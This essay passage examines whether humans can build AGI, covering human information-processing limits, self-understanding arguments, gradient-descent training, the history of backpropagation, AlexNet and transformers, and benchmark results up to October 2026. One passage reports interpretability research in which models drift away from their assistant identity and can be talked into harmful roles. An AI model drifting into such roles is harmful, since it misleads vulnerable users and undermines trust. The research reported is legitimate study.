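Slow movement doesn't seem to explain why people process information so slowly, because they are also slow when they only have to memorise. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements. One record holder memorised his in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and took about as long again to make the moves. Memory competitions give similar rates. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second, and one who memorised the order of a deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18.

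The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and roughly one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does. Zheng and Meister attribute much of this gap to the senses processing thousands of things in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to handle one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give them an enormous advantage.

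The rates behind the headline figure vary by task. In the paper's table, they range from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with speech at 39. Some of the spread depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for speech when researchers count sounds, but about 13 when they count words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He accepted the argument for conscious tasks.

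A more important objection for research is that the method measures choices rather than the thinking behind them. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that the rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder doesn't. He writes that it is still an open question whether a faster internal stream of plans or meanings exists. He also notes that a short sentence can convey a lot because the speaker and listener already share much knowledge. An engineer who tells a colleague to "try a smaller learning rate" transmits very few bits, but the colleague may need a week to act on the suggestion.

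### What the limits do to research

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so choosing one produces around 5 bits. If she thinks for twenty minutes, her output is 0.004 bits per second, even though she is working the whole time. Similarly, picking one experiment from a thousand candidates produces 10 bits, which a typist produces in a second, but choosing well can take months. Research is rarely slow because scientists can't output their decisions fast enough.

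Taking in information is more of a problem. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through 44 million words a year. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 language model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reading that much at the same pace would take more than 250,000 years. The builders of such models have not read most of the training data and must rely on samples and automatic filters.

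Working memory matters most when several things depend on each other at once. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting statistics to explain graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others. Their accuracy fell sharply between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. An AI researcher faces a similar problem when the best learning rate depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and how many examples the model sees at once. She may never picture the whole relationship, but she can have a computer try hundreds of combinations and keep the best one. The same limit will affect people who check code written by AI systems.

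In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy collected examples of tasks that people find very hard or impossible. He quotes François Chollet, another AI researcher, who observed that human minds are poorly suited to problems requiring a large working memory, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers. This is true of mental arithmetic, but long multiplication on paper breaks the problem into a hundred single-digit products, so a child only has to keep track of two digits and perhaps a carry at each step.

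Writing things down doesn't make some of his other examples easy. People can't tell a patient's sex or whether the patient smokes from a photograph of the back of the eye, but neural networks can predict both fairly well. The people who built those networks gave a machine an ability they lacked themselves. The sufficiency claim requires that this be possible on a far larger scale. The remaining worry is that building AGI might require one person to grasp something that can't be chunked or written down in steps, and the most popular candidate is human intelligence itself.

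### Whether a mind can understand itself

There is an old joke, usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh, that if the brain were simple enough for people to understand, people would be too simple to understand it. As an argument about AGI it goes like this:

1. To build a machine as intelligent as people, people must understand how human intelligence works.
2. No mind can fully understand a system as complex as itself.
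3. So people can't build a machine as intelligent as they are.

Chalmers's idea of copying a brain by brute force was one way to deny the first premise. The second premise has some intuitive support, since a mind with a complete model of itself would apparently have to fit that model inside itself. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying every synapse in a brain would take at most $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits. At 10 bits per second, a person would need up to 1.6 million years to read that description.

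But understanding something seldom means memorising every part of it. The same paper puts an upper limit of $6 \times 10^9$ bits on the information in the human genome, which a person could read in 19 years. If the genome and a lifetime's experience are enough to produce an intelligent brain, then some description of how to make one must be much shorter than a full description of the brain itself. Reading the genome wouldn't explain intelligence, but the size of the finished brain is little evidence of how complex its principles are.

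The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that human brains could simply happen to be too weak to understand themselves. He thought there might be no fundamental barrier to self-understanding like the one the logician Kurt Gödel had found in formal systems, where any consistent system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. A giraffe's brain probably works on much the same principles as a human one, he wrote, but is far below the level needed to understand them. People could be just below that level or above it.

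If there is a fixed threshold for understanding how intelligence works and people are slightly below it, a possibility Hofstadter raised, a modest enhancement might be enough. But if no mind can understand a system as complex as itself, making people smarter won't help them understand themselves, because their minds will have become more complex as well. Neither Hofstadter nor anyone since has found a way to tell which side of such a threshold people are on. The concepts that McGinn considers closed to human minds would probably stay closed unless enhancement gave people a new way of forming concepts.

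*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) discusses whether an AI could repeatedly improve itself. It repeats Yampolskiy's earlier argument that human programmers already have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but don't understand how it creates their intelligence. Human-level ability may therefore not be enough for self-improvement, and Yampolskiy found it unclear how far above people an AI would have to be to overcome the "complexity barrier" to understanding itself. He offered this as something "one may argue", and also allowed that a system below human level might be capable of self-improvement. The argument fairly describes how little people know, but biologists have been able to read whole human genomes for only about a quarter of a century, so their failure to decipher one is weak evidence that they never will.

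The science fiction writer Ted Chiang illustrated the objection with a roundworm in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that he was arguing against the prospect of an intelligence explosion. The worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons, and biologists have studied it for decades without fully understanding its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Chiang thought people would probably need most of them to understand the worm's 302. He wrote that this ratio is a bad sign for people's chances of understanding themselves.

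Biologists published a nearly complete map of the neural connections of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The signals didn't travel as the wiring map predicted, partly because some neurons communicate by releasing chemicals outside the mapped connections.

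This may be more because the worm's neurons are hard to observe than because the worm is hard to comprehend. It is about a millimetre long, and for most of those decades nobody could record from its whole brain while it was alive. Chiang's ratio would also rule out understanding some things that people do understand. In 2024 Nvidia announced a graphics processor with 208 billion transistors, more than two for every neuron in a human brain, and its engineers understand it far better than anyone understands the worm. They can because people designed it in parts that are simple to describe, whereas the worm evolved under no pressure to be easy to understand.

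### How groups build what no member understands

Intel's first commercial microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, few enough for a small team to lay out by hand. Nobody could lay out 208 billion by hand. Architects decide what a processor of that size should do, and hardware engineers describe its behaviour in code. Software translates the code into networks of logic gates, and other software places the gates and wires them together. Separate teams test the design on simulators and banks of specialised machines before a factory makes the chip, using equipment that other companies spent decades developing.

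Each group works with a simplified description of what the others have made. Someone designing the unit that adds numbers can treat a logic gate as a box with known inputs and outputs and ignore the electrons inside. This is chunking again, with the chunks stored in documents and software instead of one person's head. If every component consisted of four smaller ones, so that an engineer never had to think about more than four parts at a time, 19 levels would cover the whole chip, because $4^{19}$ is about 275 billion. Real designs aren't this tidy, but the calculation shows why a four-item memory doesn't limit people to small machines.

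The method fails when the simplified descriptions leave out something important. In 2018 researchers disclosed two security flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in processors from several manufacturers. To save time, these chips predict which instructions are coming next and carry them out early. When a prediction is wrong, the chip discards the results but leaves traces in its fast memory, which an attacker can use to work out secret data. Specialists understood both the prediction and the fast memory well, but for about twenty years almost nobody noticed that the combination could expose secrets. If intelligence depends on many interactions of this kind, dividing the work among specialists will help less than it did with chips.

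Coordination also gets harder as teams grow. A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 contains 4,950. The economist Benjamin Jones studied another problem, which he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, so they study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need larger teams.

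Jones tested this on a large set of American patents in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). The age at which inventors first patented an invention was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, and the average team was growing by about 17 percent per decade. Inventors were also becoming less likely to switch fields. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he estimated that the age at which Nobel laureates and other famous inventors began active research rose from about 23 to about 31 over the twentieth century. They did not make up for the late start by being more productive later in life.

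These figures show that pooling ability gets harder, which mostly increases $T$. The burden would become a threshold if learning what was already known took a whole career. Someone who starts research at 31 and retires at 65 has 34 years, and at a loss of eight years per century it would take more than four hundred years to use those up. Specialisation and better teaching could extend this further. The trend is a reason to expect each researcher to contribute less over time, and perhaps a reason to value enhancement, but it doesn't show that the work will stop.

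### Building without understanding

One reply answers the second premise by pointing out that people can pool their abilities, and a group can understand more than any single mind. The other reply denies the first premise, that people have to understand intelligence to build it. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI when they don't…*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of natural selection, which produced human intelligence without understanding it. The page adds that AI researchers have come a long way by using gradient descent, which doesn't require them to understand intelligence.

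To see why, it helps to follow the training of a language model. People first decide four things:

- **The architecture.** They choose the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, including how many layers the network has and how wide they are. This leaves a great many numbers, the parameters, unspecified.
- **The objective.** They choose a measure of error for training to reduce.
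- **The data.** They collect and filter text, usually from the internet, books and computer code.
- **The computing power.** They decide how many chips to use and for how long.

The parameters start out random, so the untrained network produces gibberish. The program gives it a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. If $x_i$ is the token that actually comes next and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, the average error over $N$ tokens is

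$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A network that gives the right token a probability of 10 percent has an error of 2.30 on that token, and one that gives it 12 percent has an error of 2.12. The program then calculates the gradient $\nabla L$, which shows how the error would change if each parameter became slightly larger, and moves them all a small distance in the direction that reduces it:

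$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. The program repeats this on new text, often hundreds of thousands of times. Companies usually train the resulting model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with automatic scoring. People write the tasks and scoring rules, but an optimisation procedure still finds the parameters.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it might take to repeat evolution. Gradient descent is a much more efficient search than evolution. A mutation changes a few things at random, and selection acts only on whether the whole animal did better or worse. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter, and calculating it takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards on the same text.

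The instructions for all this can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a program called nanoGPT that defines a language model in about 300 lines and trains it in about 300 more. It can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026 for anyone to download, has about a trillion. At 50 lines to a page, nanoGPT would fill 12 pages, while a trillion parameters at one per line would fill 20 billion single-sided pages, a stack about 2,000 kilometres high.

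The comparison somewhat understates the code required, because nanoGPT relies on large software libraries and Moonshot needed far more code to train its model on thousands of chips. But even if Moonshot's training took ten million lines, there would be 100,000 parameters for each line. Making a network ten times larger mostly means changing a few settings, so the code hardly grows with the size of the network.

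Training can also find methods that its designers never thought of. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) examines a tiny network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The network represented the numbers as rotations around circles and combined them using trigonometry that nobody had given it. The researchers understood addition and every line of the training program, but they had to reverse-engineer the trained network to discover how it added.

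Builders still need to understand a good deal to recognise when a training run is failing, choose an architecture that learns well, and decide what to measure. But they can see from a falling error that a change has helped even if they don't know why, so they can often use measurement where they lack a theory. Chiang anticipated a reply like this. He wrote that some people imagine intelligent systems have hidden "intelligence knobs" that one could turn without understanding the system, but he wasn't sure there were many good candidates. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had published a fairly good one a year earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a model's error falls by about 5 percent each time the number of parameters doubles, given enough data and computing power.

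Lower error at predicting text is not the same as general intelligence, and the method for reducing that error could stop working before it produces general intelligence. Deutsch would say that it must, because on his view no amount of such progress can replace a theory of how minds create explanations. The website's argument is about what past progress required, and the remaining steps might require more. Still, contrary to the self-understanding objection, training a network shows that understanding does not have to come first for a wide range of abilities that people once considered signs of intelligence.

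### What the builders still can't explain

Builders who use this method end up with a system they can't fully explain or predict. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI said it had accurately forecast the model's final error from smaller models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Particular abilities were harder to forecast. On one task, several earlier models had done worse the larger they were, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

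Interpretability researchers are beginning to work out what happens inside trained networks. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot behave like a helpful assistant rather than one of the many other characters it could play. They had three open-weight models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, and recorded the activity inside each network. The main difference among the activity patterns was how closely the role resembled the usual assistant.

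Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end made it more willing to claim another identity, and sometimes led it to adopt a mystical, theatrical style. Long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users could cause the same drift without anyone altering the activity directly. Keeping the activity within its normal range made the models more stable and harder to talk into harmful roles.

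This finding counts as understanding because it let the researchers predict what a change inside the network would do and then test the prediction. But it covers very little of the network. The largest of the three models represents its state at each layer with 8,192 numbers, and the researchers had found one meaningful direction in the space those numbers define. That direction helps explain when the model will stop acting like an assistant, but not how it proves a theorem or writes a program. People who can't explain those things will find it harder to make such a system safe.

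## The historical record of AI built by unenhanced people

Unenhanced people have been trying to build intelligent machines for about seventy-five years, and their progress is the most direct evidence of whether they can succeed. But nobody can rerun the period with smarter researchers for comparison. The record also contains only the ideas that somebody had. An idea too hard for anyone to think of would appear, at most, as a period without progress, which slow computers would also cause.

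### Early estimates of the effort

Alan Turing's paper on the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, also estimated the work involved. Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to play the game well would take up about $10^9$ binary digits, half the size of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years would write

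$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9 \text{ digits},$$

as long as they took no holidays and "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to 3,000 years of labour. The sum covers only the writing, and assumes that the sixty workers know what to write.

Cyc was the nearest thing to Turing's sixty workers. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. Estimates of the labour range from about 1,000 to 2,000 person-years. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the result "large but spotty". He wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that common sense was still the area where AI was farthest from human level.

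Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would help. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine.

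This second plan worked much better, though late. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk to a person and a machine for five minutes and say which was which. The participants were right 27 percent of the time when the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 44 percent of the time when it was Meta's Llama 3.1. Both models were told to play a particular character. Llama's 405 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, fill $6.5 \times 10^{12}$ bits, about 6,500 times Turing's estimate of the storage needed, although a smaller model might do as well. Turing also thought that the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough, which was wrong by a much larger factor.

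By 1955 the estimates had become much smaller. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people for two months, or less than two years of labour. The proposal offered "a significant advance" on one or more problems, such as using language and forming abstractions, though people often retell it as a promise to solve AI in a summer. McCarthy and his three colleagues thought the main obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of existing machines.

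The ten people never really worked together. McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written fifty years later, reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half the money, and that the participants came at different times and stuck to their own research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic, but the breakthrough towards human-level AI that McCarthy had hoped for did not happen. Nilsson's *John McCarthy* (2012) reports that McCarthy later said the workshop had not accomplished much. The summer is therefore poor evidence about what ten able people could have done in two months of joint work, although nothing in the following decades suggests that they would have come close.

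McCarthy's estimate of what it would take to build AI grew over time. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. According to Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, by 1978 McCarthy was saying that AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The list was a joke, but it is one of the few attempts to state how much ability building AI takes, and everyone named on it had an unenhanced brain.

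By the 2000s McCarthy thought that AI most likely needed fundamental new ideas, which made its arrival unpredictable. "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years," he wrote in slides from 2004. In the same slides he said that neither bigger neural networks nor computers a thousand times faster would be enough. He believed that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. Since then bigger networks and faster computers have achieved far more than he expected, though new ideas also contributed.

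### Backpropagation

Training a neural network requires the gradient of its error, and backpropagation is an efficient way of calculating it. Suppose a parameter $w$ affects the activity $h$ of some unit, $h$ affects the output $y$, and $y$ affects the error $L$. The chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \frac{dL}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dw}.$$

The program starts at the error and works backwards, reusing the factors it has already calculated when it reaches parameters further back. Without this method, it could change each parameter slightly in turn and rerun the network to measure the effect on the error, but for the smallest version of GPT-2 that would take 124 million runs for a single step of training.

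Backpropagation relies on the chain rule, which Leibniz knew in 1676. Control theorists were using closely related methods by the 1960s. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in a 1970 master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations, but he did not mention neural networks. Liu reports in *backstory of backpropagation* that Paul Werbos worked the method out for himself in 1971 and struggled for about a decade to publish it. The psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982, and a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous.

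David Parker and Yann LeCun also published related work on backpropagation in 1985, according to the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making their own discovery, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) adds that Werbos's work got little appreciation until Parker came across it. Rumelhart counted at least three independent discoveries and thought there might be more. Because several people discovered backpropagation independently, it was probably not at the very edge of human ability.

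On the other hand, very capable people missed backpropagation for years. In the early 1960s Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single artificial neuron with a gradient, then tried and failed to train two layers of them. Widrow later said they would have given their eye teeth for something like backpropagation. Their neurons could only be on or off, as many researchers then believed real neurons to be. A small change in the input to such a unit usually doesn't change the output, so $dy/dh$ is zero and so is the whole product. They needed a unit that responded smoothly, but tried other tricks instead. Frank Rosenblatt, another pioneer of neural networks, covered smooth units in a 1962 book, but apparently never trained them with a gradient. Liu finds it puzzling that none of these pioneers found backpropagation, and lists bad luck as the most likely explanation.

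When Rumelhart described backpropagation to Hinton, he too first argued that it wouldn't work, partly because training would get stuck in mediocre solutions. Hinton preferred a more elegant method of his own, spent more than a year trying to make it work well, and returned to backpropagation in what he called a moment of desperation. When he asked his students for a volunteer to program it, they all refused. More intelligence might have saved some of this time, but these people already understood the mathematics. They were wrong about which methods were promising, and only experiments corrected them.

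Backpropagation remained disappointing even after 1986. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a recollection that a rival technique, the support vector machine, did better on handwritten digits, backpropagation's showpiece, and that researchers then lost interest. In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hinton and two of his students wrote that backpropagation had disappointed because deep networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s.

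### AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described AlexNet, a network for recognising what is in a photograph. It had five convolutional layers, which slide the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so the network does not have to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately for each part of the image. Three further layers combined the results. They trained the network's 60 million parameters on more than a million images sorted into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

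Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were Hinton's graduate students. Krizhevsky programmed the network on one computer with two Nvidia graphics cards and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*. Few machine learning researchers used neural networks before this result, but almost all did afterwards.

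"Three people" is a misleading count, though. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built the ImageNet collection, paying nearly 49,000 online workers to sort the images. The graphics cards came from an industry that had spent years improving video game graphics. Convolutional networks dated from around 1980, and LeCun had trained them with backpropagation by 1989. The Toronto group supplied the conviction that all this would work together at a larger scale, along with some useful tricks and a lot of patient adjustment. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had done similar work in 2011, when they trained convolutional networks on graphics cards and won a contest in recognising traffic signs.

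AlexNet also provides a rough check on McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. Training it on two graphics cards took five to six days and about $5 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, could manage at most 160 million operations a second, so it would have needed about a century. McCarthy could have answered that a programmer who understood vision might not need so many operations, but nobody has yet found such a program, and AlexNet was built without one.

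### The transformer

The network design behind today's language models has eight authors, most of them at Google. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, called it the transformer. Earlier language networks usually read one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. In a transformer each position in the text can draw directly on others. Position $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a list of numbers that encodes what it is looking for, and every position $j$ produces a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The network compares the query with each key and takes a weighted average of the values:

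$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of each query. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the position of "it" can give a large weight to "trophy". Training finds the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

During training the computer can do these sums for all positions at once, which suits graphics processors very well. This time there was almost no wait for data or hardware. The paper's larger translation model trained in three and a half days on eight processors, and within three years OpenAI had trained a transformer with 175 billion parameters.

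Parts of the transformer's design predate the 2017 paper that introduced it. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation network in 2014, and Jürgen Schmidhuber points to related mechanisms he published in the early 1990s. The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, credits the 2017 paper with a particular combination of attention, positional information, training recipe and hardware-friendly calculations that worked on real text. Nobody seems to have found the whole combination independently, but it became public so quickly that nobody had much reason to look for it. The lack of independent discovery is therefore weak evidence of how hard it was to find.

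None of these advances required intelligence beyond the existing human range. They depended on ideas that small groups could come up with and check, and on data and hardware that very large groups had produced for other reasons. This record reflects a selection effect, because people tend to find the ideas within their reach first, so the next advance could be harder.

### The bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued from this history that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem, and by a large margin. He wrote that researchers repeatedly build what they know into a program, which is satisfying and helps for a while. Progress then levels off, and someone eventually overtakes them with search or learning on faster computers.

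His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers had wanted programs that reasoned about positions as grandmasters do, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second. Go seemed to require human insight for longer than chess did. In 2007 McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and blamed it on poor understanding of how people divide a position into parts. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. A successor that learned only by playing itself then beat that version 100 games to none.

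If Sutton is right, building AGI takes less ability than it seems to, because search and learning can find what the builders don't know how to write down.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people designed convolutional layers because they knew an object stays the same when it moves across an image. He argued that human ingenuity is no less important than before, but has shifted to designing networks and preparing data. Both seem partly right. Builders still need insight, but one insight about learning can replace thousands about particular tasks. Sutton's pattern also depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper, which he assumed in his essay.

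### How much came from computing power

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, have tried to separate the contributions of computing power and algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a saving of about 2.8 times a year. Epoch also found that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by four to five times a year. Taking 4.5 as the figure, and comparing the two rates on a logarithmic scale because they multiply, the share due to computing power is

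$$\frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 4.5 + \ln 2.8} \approx 0.59.$$

The eight-month figure is very uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put results from many tests on a single scale and found faster algorithmic progress, but its estimate is broadly consistent with the earlier work. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of six each year, the share of progress due to computing power would drop to about 46 percent.

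The split between gains from algorithms and gains from computing may not be well defined. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. All the improvements together, including some taken from other papers, explained a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing, so a transformer tested on a desktop computer in 1995 might well have shown too little advantage to seem worth pursuing.

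Finding better algorithms also takes computing power. Epoch estimated in 2025 that most of the computing OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to experiments, and that only a minority of its research computing went to the final training runs of the models it released. It is just as hard to tell how much of the most recent speed-up came from new ideas and how much from more computing. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and as of September 2026 it was still rising by about 14 points a year. The speed-up began around the time companies were learning to train models to reason at length before answering, a new idea that also used much more computing.

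All this makes human ability look less like the main constraint of the past fifteen years, since money could buy much of the progress. But nobody can increase spending on computers fourfold every year for long. If growth in computing power slows before AGI arrives, the remaining progress will depend more on people's ideas, and a shortage of ability could begin to matter.

### Results up to October 2026

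The abilities of AI systems have changed so quickly that claims about them are nearly useless without dates. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small interactive games that people can solve but that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about half a percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. The same model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

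FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43.

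METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This time horizon rose from three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a roughly 200-fold increase. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, and most jobs require workers to succeed more than half the time.

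### Whether these systems are general

The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Some critics doubt that systems like Astra will ever become general.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He thinks they lack a model of how the physical world behaves, which they would need to predict the results of actions and plan ahead. He also thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times as much as the text used to train a large model in early 2024. But much of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still grow up to be intelligent, so the number of bytes cannot be what matters most.

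He has also argued that errors build up. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and these errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens stays on track with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, this is less than 1 percent. The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit current systems well. Models can backtrack from a mistake and try something else, and the ones that finish half of their 12-hour tasks write far more than 500 tokens along the way.

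The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus bases a different objection on experiments he did in the 1990s. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, they tended to end those in 0 too, because they had never learned to produce a 1 in that position. A child would have picked up the rule "copy what you see". Marcus concluded that such networks do well close to their training examples and fail unpredictably further away, and he thinks general intelligence will require explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks.

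Today's models have no trouble copying odd numbers. Marcus could reply that enormous training sets have only moved the point at which models fail. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly good test of this because its games are meant to be new to the player. A rise from half a percent to 62.7 percent within six months is hard to reconcile with a fixed inability to handle new problems. The much higher score with OpenAI's own harness gives him a better argument, because people designed the harness. He still disputes that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026).

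If AGI has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, these results don't establish that anyone has built it, because they cover games, mathematics and software and leave out most of what people do at work over months. LeCun and Marcus object to the current method, but neither argues that humans are too stupid to build AGI. LeCun is working on a different kind of system that he hopes will reach human level, and Marcus has long urged researchers to combine neural networks with symbols. If they are right, $T$ is longer than the enthusiasts think, and the work may depend more on new ideas and less on computing power.

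### What history leaves open

The historical record is most useful as evidence against claims that some particular ability is beyond human builders. People have said this about strong chess, Go, fluent conversation and original mathematics, and in each case unenhanced people built a system that could do it, or began work that led to one. Anyone who now says another ability is permanently out of reach needs to explain why this case is different.

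These successes are weaker evidence about general intelligence as a whole. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would not be only a chess player, but Deep Blue was only a chess player. People were able to build it only because chess turned out to need much less general intelligence than he had supposed, and the same could be true of other tasks on which machines now do well. Researchers could keep solving tasks for decades without solving the one that matters, and the last steps could be harder than the earlier ones even if progress has been steady.

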